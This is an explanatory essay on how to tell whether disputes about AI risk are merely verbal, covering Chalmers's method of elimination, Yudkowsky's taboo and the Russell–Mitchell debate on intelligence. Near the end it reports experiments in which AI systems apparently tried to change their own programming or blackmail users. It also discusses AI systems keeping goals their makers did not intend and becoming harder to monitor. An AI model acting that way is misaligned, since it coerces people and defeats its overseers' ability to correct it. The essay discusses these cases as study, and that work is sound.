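# How to tell whether a dispute about AI risk is merely verbal

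## What makes a dispute verbal

A verbal dispute arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. Two people can agree on every fact about a thing and still contradict each other because they describe it with a word they understand differently. Philosophers have long suspected that many of their own disputes are verbal, and they have developed definitions and tests to identify which ones. The same tests apply to disputes about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). People argue over whether AI poses an "existential risk", meaning a risk of human extinction or, on broader definitions, of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. They also argue over how near we are to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term with many rival definitions that roughly means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. These arguments are partly about what will happen,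 but they may also be partly about what the words mean.

The standard example of a verbal dispute comes from *What Pragmatism Means*, a lecture in William James's 1907 book *Pragmatism*. James describes returning from a walk on a camping trip to find everyone arguing about an imagined squirrel clinging to a tree trunk and a man on the opposite side trying to see it. The man moves quickly round the tree, but the squirrel moves just as fast and keeps the trunk between them, so he never sees it. The man certainly goes round the tree, but the camp was evenly split over whether he goes round the squirrel.

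James replied that it depends on what "going round" means. If it means passing from north of the squirrel to its east, south, west and then north again, the man goes round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left, he does not, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. "Make the distinction," James told them, "and there is no occasion for any farther dispute." Most of the party accepted this, but one or two called it a "shuffling evasion" and said they meant plain English "round". Their complaint has more merit than James allowed.

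James took a general test from the story, which is to ask what practical difference it would make if one side were right. If nobody can find any, the dispute is idle. But some disputes that fail this test are not verbal. *Verbal Disputes* (David Chalmers, 2011) gives the example of a dispute over whether the number of odd digits in the first 10^100 digits of pi is odd or even. The answer makes no practical difference, but the dispute isn't verbal, because the question has an answer and both sides mean the same thing by every word in it.

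### Chalmers's definition

Chalmers looks instead at where the dispute comes from. When one party asserts a sentence S and the other rejects it, their dispute is verbal if they disagree about the meaning of some expression T in S and the dispute over S arises wholly from that disagreement. In the squirrel case, S is "the man goes round the squirrel" and T is "go round".

Chalmers uses "in virtue of" to mean that the disagreement over meaning explains the dispute over S, and that merely causing it is not enough. If two people quarrel over a definition, come to hate each other, and then contradict each other out of spite, their later disputes are not verbal. A rough check is to ask whether the parties, if reasonable, would agree about S once they agreed on what T means. The campers would, but two people who disagree over whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer would not, since they already share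 a meaning for "murderer" and disagree about what Simpson did. The check can give the wrong result, because a friendly talk about definitions might put both parties in an agreeable mood and end a dispute that was about facts.

One could also object to the order of explanation. Perhaps the campers have no beliefs about the meaning of "go round" and simply apply it differently, or perhaps they disagree about the meaning because they disagree about the case. Chalmers leaves open whether this is right. He uses the definition to point to a familiar phenomenon and does not claim that it draws an exact boundary. Leaving the question open matters little in practice, since the rough check works without any view on which disagreement explains the other.

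A simpler test, which compares the parties' definitions, would miss many verbal disputes because people often cannot define their words. On this test, a dispute is verbal if the parties would define the disputed sentence differently and they agree on whether each spelled-out version is true. The squirrel case passes, given James's two glosses, and any dispute that passes is very probably verbal. Chalmers gives an example that might not pass, in which Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, holds against the naturalist Linnaeus that the whale is a fish. Both can agree that whales are like typical fish on the surface and like mammals in the ways that matter to biologists. They disagree about which of these similarities should determine what counts as a "fish". They can disagree about this without either having a definition of "fish" to offer, so there may be no spelled-out versions to compare.

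Another candidate definition uses propositions, the claims that speakers make with sentences. A dispute is verbal if and only if the sentence expresses one proposition, p, for one party and a different one, q, for the other; one party asserts p, the other denies q, and both accept that p is true and q false. Most people would probably explain the squirrel dispute this way. Chalmers changes one detail to produce a counterexample. Suppose the campers use "go round" with deference to their community, so that they mean whatever English speakers in general mean by it. Suppose also that English speakers use it in only one sense, say the compass sense. Everyone in the camp then expresses the same proposition, which one side asserts and the other wrongly denies. By the propositions definition, the dispute is not verbal. Yet it has no more substance than before, since everyone agrees how the man and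 the squirrel moved, and a good dictionary would settle it. James's more heated disputants, who used "round" as plain English, were more or less in this position.

Two journalists might both defer to specialists on what "existential risk" means. One thinks specialists mean only extinction, while the other thinks they also include a permanent loss of human control. Both journalists expect the same future. If specialists had one settled meaning, one journalist would be wrong about vocabulary, but correcting that mistake would not change what either of them expects from AI.

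Chalmers therefore counts the deferential squirrel dispute as verbal. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, a revised version of the article, he replies that a critic who insists it is not really verbal can call it "schmerbal" instead, because the choice of word doesn't matter.

### Partly verbal and merely verbal disputes

Few real arguments are as pure as the squirrel. A dispute is partly verbal when it comes partly from a difference over meaning and partly from a difference over facts or values. One party takes S to mean p, the other takes it to mean q, and they also disagree about p, about q, or about both. Clearing up the word makes such a dispute smaller and leaves the rest standing. (Agreement can be verbal too, when two people assent to the same sentence and mean different things by it.)

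A verbal dispute may matter a great deal. It is merely verbal only when nothing the parties care about depends on how people use the word. Kocurek's *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans* discusses the example of New York, which charges a sales tax of nearly 9% on sandwiches and lists burritos as sandwiches in a state tax bulletin. Two people who know what goes into a burrito can still argue over whether it is a sandwich, and a burrito seller has money at stake in the answer. Chalmers makes the same point about "torture" and "terrorism", where the label changes how a community regards an act. Some of these disputes are about how people should use the word, and they need different handling from misunderstandings about what someone means by it.

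Writers use the label "merely verbal" in different ways. Kocurek keeps it for mix-ups, such as when one speaker says that Bancroft went to the bank, meaning the place with money, and another denies it, meaning the riverside. The dispute over whether a burrito is a sandwich is different, because both sides know they use "sandwich" differently and are arguing about how to use it. *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, a thesis from the University of St Andrews, separates "talking past each other" from "not really disagreeing" and argues that either can occur without the other. It also argues that the philosophers' own dispute about verbal disputes is verbal, which is a good reason not to argue too hard over the label. Whichever label a dispute gets, one can check case by case whether anything depends on the disputed word.

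Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people having it, so the same sentence can give rise to a verbal dispute in one case and a factual one in another. If the campers agree on all the movements, their dispute over "the man goes round the squirrel" is verbal. It would be factual if they agreed that he went round some animal but one of them thought it was a mouse. The same is true of "AGI already exists". Two engineers may agree on everything that current systems can and cannot do, and have a merely verbal dispute because one of them won't call a system AGI unless it can also do physical work. Another pair may both take "AGI" to mean a system that can do any office job, but disagree about how well current systems do those jobs, which is a question of fact. Anyone who dismisses a debate as semantics therefore needs to say who the parties are and what they already agree on.

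### Hirsch's test and Jenkins's account

Eli Hirsch argues that many philosophical disputes about which physical objects exist are merely verbal. On his test, a dispute is verbal if each side would have to grant that the other speaks truly in its own language, whatever the parties believe about meaning. *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense* (Hirsch 2005) begins with an acquaintance who maintained that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. In an imagined community as close as possible to the actual English-speaking one, except that everybody talks as she does, "cup" would plainly mean something like any vessel designed for drinking, so "a glass is a cup" would be true. In the language of people who talk as Hirsch does, the sentence is false. Both sides would have to grant this, and the only question left is which language is ordinary English. The test also works for speakers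 who defer to others about what words mean, because in the imagined community everyone they defer to talks the same way.

Hirsch denies that every dispute can be treated as verbal in this way. He relies on the principle of charity, which says that, other things being equal, an interpreter should read a community's shared assertions so that they come out true or at least reasonable. The interpreter should also consider which assertions people would retract. A friend of Hirsch's believes that a ball thrown into the air hits the ground much faster than it left the hand. A few experiments would get the friend to retract this, and the same goes for an imagined community of people who agree with him. So they speak ordinary English and know too little physics. Hirsch thinks most disputes are of this kind. For example, there is no obvious way to begin constructing a plausible reading on which believers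 and atheists both speak truly about God.

Retraction is the part of the test that carries over best to AI. If someone predicts that AI progress will stall but would withdraw the prediction after seeing certain results, they are making a forecast and probably not just using "progress" in an odd way.

Hirsch's test faces two objections. Chalmers describes two people who agree that Sue said something false while believing it to be true, and who agree on how far to blame her. One of them says she lied, momentarily thinking that any false statement is a lie, a mistake that a little reflection would correct. The mistake has nothing to do with deference, so moving everyone to imagined communities does not help, and Chalmers concludes that Hirsch's test wrongly classes the dispute as nonverbal. Marsh (2010), in *Is the Hirsch–Sider Dispute Merely Verbal?*, raises a more awkward objection. Hirsch's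 opponent Theodore Sider holds that "there is" has a single best meaning, the one that matches the structure of reality, and so that disputes about what exists are genuine. In interpreting a language, Sider gives fit with that structure more weight than charity, while Hirsch does the reverse. A charitable interpreter would conclude that the two mean different things by "interpretation" and that each speaks truly in his own language. Hirsch's test therefore makes his own dispute with Sider merely verbal, and Marsh suspects that the test is at fault.

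Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, defines only merely verbal disputes. Two parties have one if they are sincerely engaged in what looks like a dispute, do not disagree about its subject matter, and only seem to because they use some language differently. Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, gives a clear example. Anna, who is German, mixes up the English number words and says that one billion is 10^6. Ben objects, even though they both know all the arithmetic.

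The weak point in Jenkins's account is the term "subject matter". Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, describes a pub argument about the US primaries. Aidan says that Sanders won the election with 79.6% of the vote, and Evan says it was 69.8%. Both are right, because Aidan means Alaska and Evan means Hawaii. The subject matter could be Sanders's result or two separate results. Jenkins lets subject matter shift with context, but Miller objects that this gives no way to say what it is in a given case. Miller would replace it with common ground, meaning what everyone in a conversation accepts, believes that everyone accepts, and so on. A dispute is then merely verbal when both claims already belong to the common ground and the parties miss this because of how they use their words. That seems to demand too much, since strangers arguing about AI often talk past each other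 with little idea of what the other side accepts.

Knoll adds that whether two people are talking past each other depends on what they mean in that conversation, so a merely verbal dispute does not show that the question itself is trivial. Two people might have a merely verbal dispute about whether AI will kill everyone, for example, even though the question is serious.

### An argument for AI risk in two premises

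Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2026), analyse a short argument that AI threatens humanity:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to deny either that AI will become extremely powerful or that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. Scientific barriers or a worldwide ban might keep AI from becoming that powerful. Powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that don't. A reader needs to know what several of these words mean before choosing which claim to reject.

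"Extremely powerful" occurs in both premises. The three philosophers mean capable enough to threaten humanity's survival, and they do not think this requires superintelligence (AI more intelligent than humans). Millions of human-level systems in control of weapons and much of the economy might be enough. A sceptic who takes the phrase to mean "superintelligent" may therefore deny that AI will become extremely powerful while agreeing with them about everything human-level systems could do. The phrase can also mean different things in the two premises. Someone might accept that AI will become extremely powerful, meaning very good at most work, and accept that extremely powerful AI would destroy humanity, meaning AI that could overpower everyone. Those two claims do not together imply that AI will destroy humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make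 this objection to a different two-premise argument, in which they think the meaning of "intelligence" shifts.

The meaning of "destroy humanity" can vary at least as much. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne include extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world where AI holds political control but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. They note that a stricter definition of doom gives a lower probability. Suppose two forecasters both put 2% on extinction, 3% on near-extinction and 10% on loss of autonomy, as separate outcomes. If one counts only extinction as destroying humanity and the other counts all three, they will give probabilities of 2% and 15%, even though they agree about the future.

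People can also agree on the facts but disagree about who destroyed humanity. If a terrorist group kills everyone with the help of AI, one person may blame the AI and another the terrorists. A dispute over whether AI "will" destroy humanity can also be verbal if the two sides have different periods in mind. *AI Survival Stories* covers the next few thousand years, so a sceptic thinking only of the next twenty could reject the first premise without contradicting the paper.

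Some of the disagreement doesn't depend on what any of these words mean. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) objects that the journal version of the paper, which came out before the 2026 posting, fails to substantiate the claim that extremely powerful AI systems will enter into destructive conflict with humanity. In reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend, among other things, the claim that AIs will form goals that conflict with human ones. The two sides could agree on a definition of "extremely powerful" and still disagree about whether AIs will form such goals.

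## Removing the contested word

A disagreement about whether AIs will form dangerous goals can be mistaken for one about whether they will become "extremely powerful". One way to reveal the real disagreement is to settle what the phrase means, either by finding out how other people use it or by distinguishing its senses, as James did with "going round". But finding out how a community uses a word may take a proper survey, and people often can't define their words well enough for anyone to separate the senses. Chalmers therefore recommends a way of detecting verbal disputes that doesn't depend on analysing meanings, which he calls the method of elimination. The parties try to state their disagreement without using the contested word.

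### The method of elimination

Anyone using the method should start by writing down the disputed sentence S, who the parties are, and what they already agree on. The rest goes as follows:

1. Bar the contested word T, together with any words that both parties accept as synonyms of it.
2. Look for a sentence S′ in the remaining vocabulary that the parties disagree about. Their disagreement over S′ must not be verbal, and it must be part of their dispute over S.
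3. If S′ contains another suspect word, bar that word too and look again.
4. If the parties find a suitable S′, their original dispute was not wholly verbal. What they disagree about in S′ is the residual disagreement.
5. If they find none, the original dispute was wholly verbal, except in the rare case where the language has no other words for the point at issue.

Two people might disagree over whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer. Without using the words "murderer" and "murder", they can still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. Nobody would think they were arguing about the meaning of "slashed", so their original dispute was not wholly verbal.

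Suppose two people disagree over whether Pluto is a planet but agree about its size, its orbit and everything else that astronomers have measured. If they can't use the word "planet", neither has an obvious way to contradict the other. If they can't find any way to do so, their dispute was verbal.

Step 2 is circular, because the user must judge whether the new disagreement is verbal to find out whether the old one was. Chalmers accepts this. He offers the method as a heuristic that uses clear cases to help decide unclear ones, and says it is neither a definition nor a mechanical procedure. The circularity does little harm when the new sentence is much clearer than the old one, as in the knife example. If the new sentence is just as unclear, the parties have to apply the method again to that sentence.

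### When one dispute is part of another

Two people who disagree about Pluto may also disagree about football. They can state that disagreement without "planet", but it has nothing to do with Pluto, so the method needs a test of relevance. Chalmers does not require S′ to be a definition or paraphrase of S, which would bring back the problem of defining words. It is enough if the parties disagree over S partly because they disagree over S′. For practical use he puts this as two conditions:

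- If the parties agreed that S′ is true, they would, if reasonable, agree that S is true.
- If they agreed that S′ is false, they would, if reasonable, agree that S is false.

The sentence about the knife passes because two people who agreed on whether Simpson slashed his ex-wife's neck would also agree on whether to call him a murderer. A sentence about football fails because agreeing on it would leave people just as divided about Pluto.

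Applied strictly, the conditions are too demanding for a partly verbal dispute. Suppose the two people disagree about the knife, and one also reserves "murderer" for people who plan their killings. Both think the killer acted on impulse. If they came to agree that Simpson did it, one would call him a murderer and the other still wouldn't. Their disagreement about the knife would therefore fail the test, even though it is most of their dispute. In slides for a talk, Chalmers requires only that settling S′ take the parties at least some of the way towards settling S. This looser version is better when a dispute may be partly verbal.

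Chalmers also restricts the test by excluding disagreements that bear on the dispute only through a question about language. The two people arguing about Pluto may disagree about whether astronomers should use their terms in whatever way is most useful to science, or about whether people should respect tradition. They may even agree that the president of the astronomical society decides what "planet" means, and disagree about who the president is. Settling any of these questions could settle whether they call Pluto a planet, but only by settling what "planet" means or ought to mean. Without the restriction, James's campers would have had a factual dispute about the squirrel as soon as they disagreed about what the dictionary said. Hardly any dispute would count as verbal, because people who use a word differently usually have some reason for it that others could contest.

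Even with this restriction, a factual question can pass the test when the dispute is wholly verbal. Chalmers describes this pattern using two people called Jo and Mo. Suppose Jo calls an AI model safe, meaning that it won't help amateurs write malware, while Mo says it isn't safe, because professionals can get it to help them. They agree about how the model behaves and differ only in how they use "safe". But they also disagree about whether the developer trained the model to refuse such requests. Jo believes the training took place, and that without it the model would help anyone. Mo believes it didn't, and that with it the model would resist even professionals. If they agreed that the training took place, both would call the model safe, and if they agreed that it didn't, neither would. The question about training therefore passes both conditions, even though the dispute over whether the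 model is safe is verbal. This requires an unusual combination of beliefs, and the false positive does at least direct Jo and Mo to a real disagreement.

### Free will and the possible outcomes

A compatibilist says that free will is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. An incompatibilist says it isn't. Someone who suspects they mean different things by "free will" can ask them to continue without using the term, and whether they still disagree will depend on the pair.

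They may turn out to disagree about whether anyone could be morally responsible for their actions if determinism were true. If so, their dispute was probably not verbal, and they would do better to argue about responsibility instead. Chalmers suggests that the philosophers P.F. Strawson and Galen Strawson disagree in this way. But "morally responsible" may be as ambiguous as "free will", so it is worth applying the method to that phrase too.

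Alternatively, they may agree that determinism leaves room for a modest degree of responsibility but rules out the stronger kind that would make people deserve retribution. They then disagree only about whether "free will" requires the stronger kind, which suggests that their dispute was verbal. Chalmers thinks this may be true of J.J.C. Smart and Derk Pereboom. Other philosophers care most about whether a person could have done otherwise, and they would need to apply the method to "could have". So there is no single answer to whether the free will debate is verbal.

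Once the parties agree on every restatement they can find, they should check whether they still disagree about something they have no other words for. Chalmers thinks this happens only with a few very basic concepts, such as the moral "ought" and consciousness. If they find no such disagreement, those who care about the subject itself can drop the dispute, and anyone who wants to keep arguing about the word should say openly that they are doing so.

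Removing the contested word can help even when nobody has misunderstood anybody. A compatibilist who has to state their thesis without the term "free will" will probably state it more clearly, with or without an opponent.

### The subscript gambit

Chalmers thinks that disputes of the form "What is X?" are especially likely to be verbal, and he has a special version of the method for them. Suppose one party says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and the other says that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. Chalmers bars the word "freedom" and calls the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. The parties then look for a disagreement they can state in these terms. They might disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, or about whether freedom₁ is what people really value. But they might agree that freedom₁ is somewhat valuable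 and brings a weaker form of responsibility, and that freedom₂ would be more valuable. If they agree on all such questions, they disagree only about which ability should be called "freedom".

The gambit works the same way for the dispute over when a belief is justified. One philosopher says that the belief must rest rationally on evidence available to the believer (justified₁), and another says that it must come from a method that tends to produce true beliefs (justified₂). They may agree that justified₁ beliefs go with having good reasons and justified₂ beliefs with getting things right. If they do, Chalmers thinks their original dispute was very likely verbal.

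The gambit is quick, but it relies on the parties' own definitions, and people can be wrong about what they mean. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, imagines two people who both use "bachelor" for unmarried men but are wrong about their own usage. One thinks the word, as they use it, covers all men, married or not, and the other thinks it covers all unmarried people, women included. They could discover their mistakes by considering cases, such as whether a married man is a bachelor. Giving each definition a subscript straight away would make the two appear to mean different things when they don't. Each definition is therefore worth testing on a few cases first.

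Some people will insist that the gambit leaves out the real question of whether freedom is freedom₁ or freedom₂. Chalmers replies that this may be a question about how people use the word, which linguists can answer, or about which concept people have in mind, which psychologists can answer. Once the parties have settled those questions and agree on what each kind of freedom is like, including how valuable it is, he can't see what else could depend on the answer.

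A critic can object that whether freedom is freedom₁ is still a question about freedom, and that a true answer is worth having for its own sake. Chalmers thinks it would be fetishistic to value this extra knowledge much. Someone who knows exactly how the man and the squirrel moved understands their movements no better after learning that the man really did "go round" the squirrel. The answer would matter if somebody offered a prize for it, but even then one could find it by settling how people use the words. A dispute over the exact position of a particle is normally pointless too, but if the path of an asteroid heading for Earth depended on the particle, studying usage would not help. One can therefore test a dispute by imagining that a great deal depended on the answer and asking whether a good dictionary would be enough to find it. Chalmers's reply is convincing for "planet" or "going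 round" but weaker for "right", since two people can agree on every other fact about an act and still seem to disagree about whether it is right.

Chalmers's broader advice is to ask what role a thing has to play instead of what it "really" is. For belief, he would list the roles it is supposed to play in explaining how people think and act. One kind of mental state may play some of these roles and another kind the rest, and then not much depends on which kind is "really" belief. Similarly, some philosophers say they don't care about the concept of knowledge, only about what knowledge really is. Chalmers thinks they would do better to say that they don't care what knowledge is, but do care whether the state they describe can explain what people expect knowledge to explain. Descriptions of roles can also contain contested words, and the parties then have to repeat the procedure on those.

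### Rationalist taboo

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already published a similar technique online. *Taboo Your Words* (Yudkowsky 2008) starts from a party game in which a player must get a partner to say "baseball" without saying "sport", "bat", "hit", "pitch" or "base". In Yudkowsky's version, the aim is to think without the word rather than to get a partner to guess it.

His main example is a tree that falls in a deserted forest. Albert says it makes a sound and Barry says it doesn't. When they give up the word "sound", Albert says the tree causes acoustic vibrations and Barry says it causes no auditory experiences, and they no longer contradict each other. If they began to argue about "acoustic vibrations", they could replace that term with "pressure waves in a material medium" and, if necessary, eventually with the wave equation.

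Yudkowsky also uses taboo to uncover disagreements that a shared word conceals. He guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would say that "artificial intelligence" will arrive within thirty years. If they had to describe their expectations without that phrase, or words like "computers" and "think", they might find that they expected quite different things. Chalmers recognises that agreement can also be merely verbal, but presents his method mainly as a way to deal with disputes.

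Tabooing a word can help a person thinking alone. In *Replace the Symbol with the Substance* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a student who goes to school to get an "education". Without that word, the student may notice that school consists of sitting next to bored teenagers, listening to familiar material and forgetting it after the exam. The convenient word had let the student lose sight of the original purpose, which was to learn something. For the same reason, Yudkowsky warns against inventing a new term to replace the old one and against treating taboo as a game won by following the rules.

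The subscript gambit appears to break the rule against new terms, because "freedom₁" is a new label. That seems harmless as long as everyone remembers the definition and can substitute it for the label, but it becomes a problem when people argue about freedom₁ at length without checking what it stands for.

A bigger difference is how many words to give up. For the free will dispute, Yudkowsky would bar "choose", "act", "decide", "determined" and "responsible" along with "free will". But Chalmers's most promising candidate for a residual disagreement was a sentence about moral responsibility, which two people who followed Yudkowsky's list from the start could not state. They would have to describe in other terms whom it is right to blame or punish, and why. This might make their disagreement clearer, or it might leave them with nothing to say. Yudkowsky offers no test for whether a new disagreement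 is part of the old one. He also does not say what to conclude when the parties have nothing to say, so someone relying on taboo alone could mistake this for agreement.

Readers of *Taboo Your Words* tried the technique in the comments. One of them, PK, asked for an explanation of "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for an AI that would be good for humanity, that didn't use "friendly" or any synonym. Michael Vassar replied that it was an optimisation process steering the universe towards "shared strong attractors in human high-level reflective aspiration". PK asked for those words to go as well, and Yudkowsky confirmed that this was the right way to use the technique. But Yudkowsky declined to give a definition, arguing that taboo cannot convey a difficult idea to people who lack the background, any more than it could teach calculus to people who don't know algebra. PK then admitted to meaning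 something like "obey me", and Yudkowsky asked whether PK would have wanted Archimedes to steer the future on that principle. By this point they were disagreeing about what a powerful AI should do, which matters much more than what "friendly" means.

Reason (2021), in *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, calls Chalmers's method "nearly identical" to the taboo that Yudkowsky had published several years earlier. The two are close, but Chalmers adds a test of relevance and an exception for basic concepts, and both are substantial. It is also unclear who came first, because Chalmers had already applied the method in a 2005 talk, "65,536 Definitions of Physicalism" (physicalism is roughly the view that everything is physical).

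### Precization

Arne Naess instead proposed keeping the contested word and making it more precise. Naess and Gullvåg (1996), in *Vagueness and Ambiguity*, call one expression a plausible interpretation of another when many people in many situations would treat the two as synonyms. An expression is a precization of another if it rules out some of the other's plausible interpretations and adds no new ones. A precization makes a sentence less ambiguous but not necessarily less vague, since even a word with only one sense, such as "bald", can have borderline cases.

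Fox (1992), in *Intellectual Origins of the "Depth" Theme in the Philosophy of Arne Naess*, illustrates this with "all men are equal". It could mean that all humans are equal before the law or that they have equal moral worth. "Equal moral worth" could mean that everyone deserves the same respect however they behave, or that they deserve it only if they observe certain social norms. These readings can be made still more precise in several different ways.

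The condition that a precization must add no new readings is a useful check on any replacement for a barred word, because an ambiguous replacement may start another verbal dispute. Naess also saw that speakers often have less definite meanings than they suppose. In Fox's account, someone who says that a ship is "of 5,000 tons" may have to admit, when asked, that they had never thought about whether a ton measures weight or volume, and so meant neither in particular. Applying the subscript gambit to such a speaker attributes to them a definition they never had. A person who restates a claim without the contested word may likewise be deciding what they mean for the first time.

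After precization, the parties have to compare their more precise claims to find out what they still disagree about. Naess and Gullvåg give a dialogue in which A says that a welfare society cannot exist without socialism. B objects that several European countries have been welfare societies under non-socialist governments. A explains that the claim was only that a welfare society cannot develop unless a "social ideology" has a strong influence in the country, and B agrees. Their disagreement looks merely verbal, but if they kept talking they might find that they meant different things by "social ideology" and agreed only in words. Naess and Gullvåg therefore treat every such verdict as provisional.

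### A checklist

- Which word should go first? Start with the one that the parties seem most likely to understand differently, and be ready to try another. Yudkowsky imagines Albert and Barry disagreeing about whether Socrates will die after drinking hemlock, without noticing it because they both call him "human". A commenter suggested barring "hemlock" instead, since Albert might be thinking of a poisonous herb and Barry of tea made from a harmless conifer.
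- Which other words should go with it? Bar the synonyms that nobody disputes. Leave related words such as "responsible" available until a sentence that contains them looks suspect, because they may be needed to state the residual disagreement.
- How far should the parties go? In a factual dispute, they can stop when they could design a test that an outsider could carry out without asking them anything, as the same commenter proposed. In a dispute about values, they can stop when each can state the other's view in words that the other accepts.
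- When is it time to give up? If the parties agree on every restatement that they and a few outsiders can think of, they can provisionally treat the dispute as verbal. If each new sentence merely swaps one synonym for another and they still feel that they disagree, they may have reached a basic concept, and they should not call the dispute verbal on that evidence alone.

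## Two worked cases on the word intelligence

In debates about AI risk, people disagree about whether a truly intelligent machine could pursue a harmful goal and whether AGI has already arrived. In both disputes, the parties seem to use the key word differently. The method of elimination can show what they still disagree about once they stop using that word.

### Would a truly intelligent machine pursue a harmful goal?

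The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell took opposite sides in a 2021 debate about existential risk. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, an online commentary, sets out their arguments. Mitchell held that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. A machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple request would lack common sense that even humans have, so she thought it a mistake to call it superhumanly intelligent.

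Russell replied that a powerful system could have goals that are good or bad for people, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. He also thought it very hard to specify what people mean by "good" in a single objective fixed in advance. According to the Computing Community Consortium, Russell used the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for.

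The disputed sentence S is "a truly intelligent machine would not pursue a harmful goal". Mitchell's argument supports S, and Russell's opposes it. Mitchell and Russell can agree that the machine in Mitchell's example would cause a catastrophe that nobody who gave it the task wanted. The word to bar is "intelligent", along with "smart" and "superhuman intelligence".

Russell's sense of the word is close to a well-known definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a formula:

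Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent and μ is any environment that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. A chess program collects plenty of reward at chess and very little elsewhere, so its score is low. Nobody can calculate an exact score, because no general procedure finds the shortest program, but Legg and Hutter show that the measure ranks some simple agents in a sensible order.

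They justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. A different weighting could reverse the ranking of two agents, so two people could accept the definition's wording and still disagree about which agent is more intelligent. Russell and Mitchell's dispute doesn't depend on the weights, so the definition is precise enough for their case.

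We can use "intelligence₁" for this skill at achieving goals and "intelligence₂" for the same skill combined with an understanding of what people mean. Mitchell can then accept that a machine with intelligence₁ might do terrible things, and Russell can accept that a machine that badly misunderstands a simple request lacks intelligence₂. Neither has to change their position, so they no longer disagree about the definition.

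The online commentary gets this far by tabooing "intelligent", and concludes that Russell and Mitchell had no real disagreement about powerful systems. That conclusion is too quick. It takes Mitchell's sense of the word to be something like being friendly or helpful, but the argument it reports from her is about understanding. A machine could understand people without being friendly to them. Once these are separate, two claims remain that the parties could dispute without using the word "intelligent":

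- A machine that is very good at achieving goals will also grasp what people want.
- A machine that grasps what people want will act on it.

Mitchell would probably deny that she was only talking about a word. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), she complained of "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence" in discussions of superhuman AI. This is easiest to read as a claim that great skill can't develop without common sense. Evidence about how minds work could support or undermine that claim.

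Chalmers's test of relevance shows how the two claims bear on the original dispute. If Russell and Mitchell agreed that both claims were true, they would both accept that a truly intelligent machine would not pursue a goal that people would hate. If they agreed that either claim was false, Russell would reject S, but Mitchell could keep it by denying that a machine that pursued such a goal was truly intelligent. The dispute was therefore partly verbal, because in the second case they would agree that the machine was dangerous and disagree only about whether to call it intelligent, which would not affect how safe it was.

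### From skill to understanding, and from understanding to action

Legg and Hutter's formula gives some support to the claim that skill brings understanding. Many environments contain people, and an agent will often collect more reward there if it can work out what they mean. An agent that did well almost everywhere would need this ability. But a machine might become dangerous long before it did well almost everywhere, so the formula can't show that every dangerous machine would understand people.

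Language models provide better evidence, because they learn from human writing. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, describes it working alone for several days on tasks from different occupations. It could hardly do that without filling in much that its instructions left out. Mitchell still argues, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), that AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as humans do. This may be true, but a system could respond correctly to what people mean even if it did so through an unfamiliar process. It therefore seems less likely than it did in 2021 that systems like these would cause a catastrophe by misunderstanding a simple request.

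Whether understanding what someone wants leads to doing it is a harder question. In people it often doesn't. A con artist may understand what a victim wants and use that knowledge to rob them. A comment under the online commentary applies the point to AI by comparing it to grown children, who sometimes realise that their parents hoped they would have other desires, and keep their own anyway. Likewise, an AI might notice a difference between the goals its training gave it and the goals its makers intended, and keep the ones it has.

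Legg and Hutter's definition allows for this. In their formula, an agent's score depends on the reward it collects from its environment, whatever the people nearby would prefer. Understanding people helps the agent whenever their behaviour affects its reward, but nothing in the formula makes it care about them. Mitchell herself may not think understanding is enough. The Santa Fe Institute quotes her as calling a grasp of humanlike concepts "an essential first step" towards teaching machines ethical ones, which implies further steps.

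These examples show only that it is possible to understand what someone wants without doing it. Developers train models to do what users want, so understanding and action might still usually go together in those models. When OpenAI released Astra, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it seemed more "alignable" than earlier models but harder to monitor, though he called these remarks very tentative. If he is right, a model could become more willing to follow people's wishes while becoming harder for people to check.

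Readers of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, argued over possible counterexamples. One mentioned experiments in which AI systems apparently tried to change their own programming or blackmail their users. Another replied that chatbots merely produce the kind of text their instructions call for. Both were discussing whether the systems had goals of their own, which is hard to settle from a transcript.

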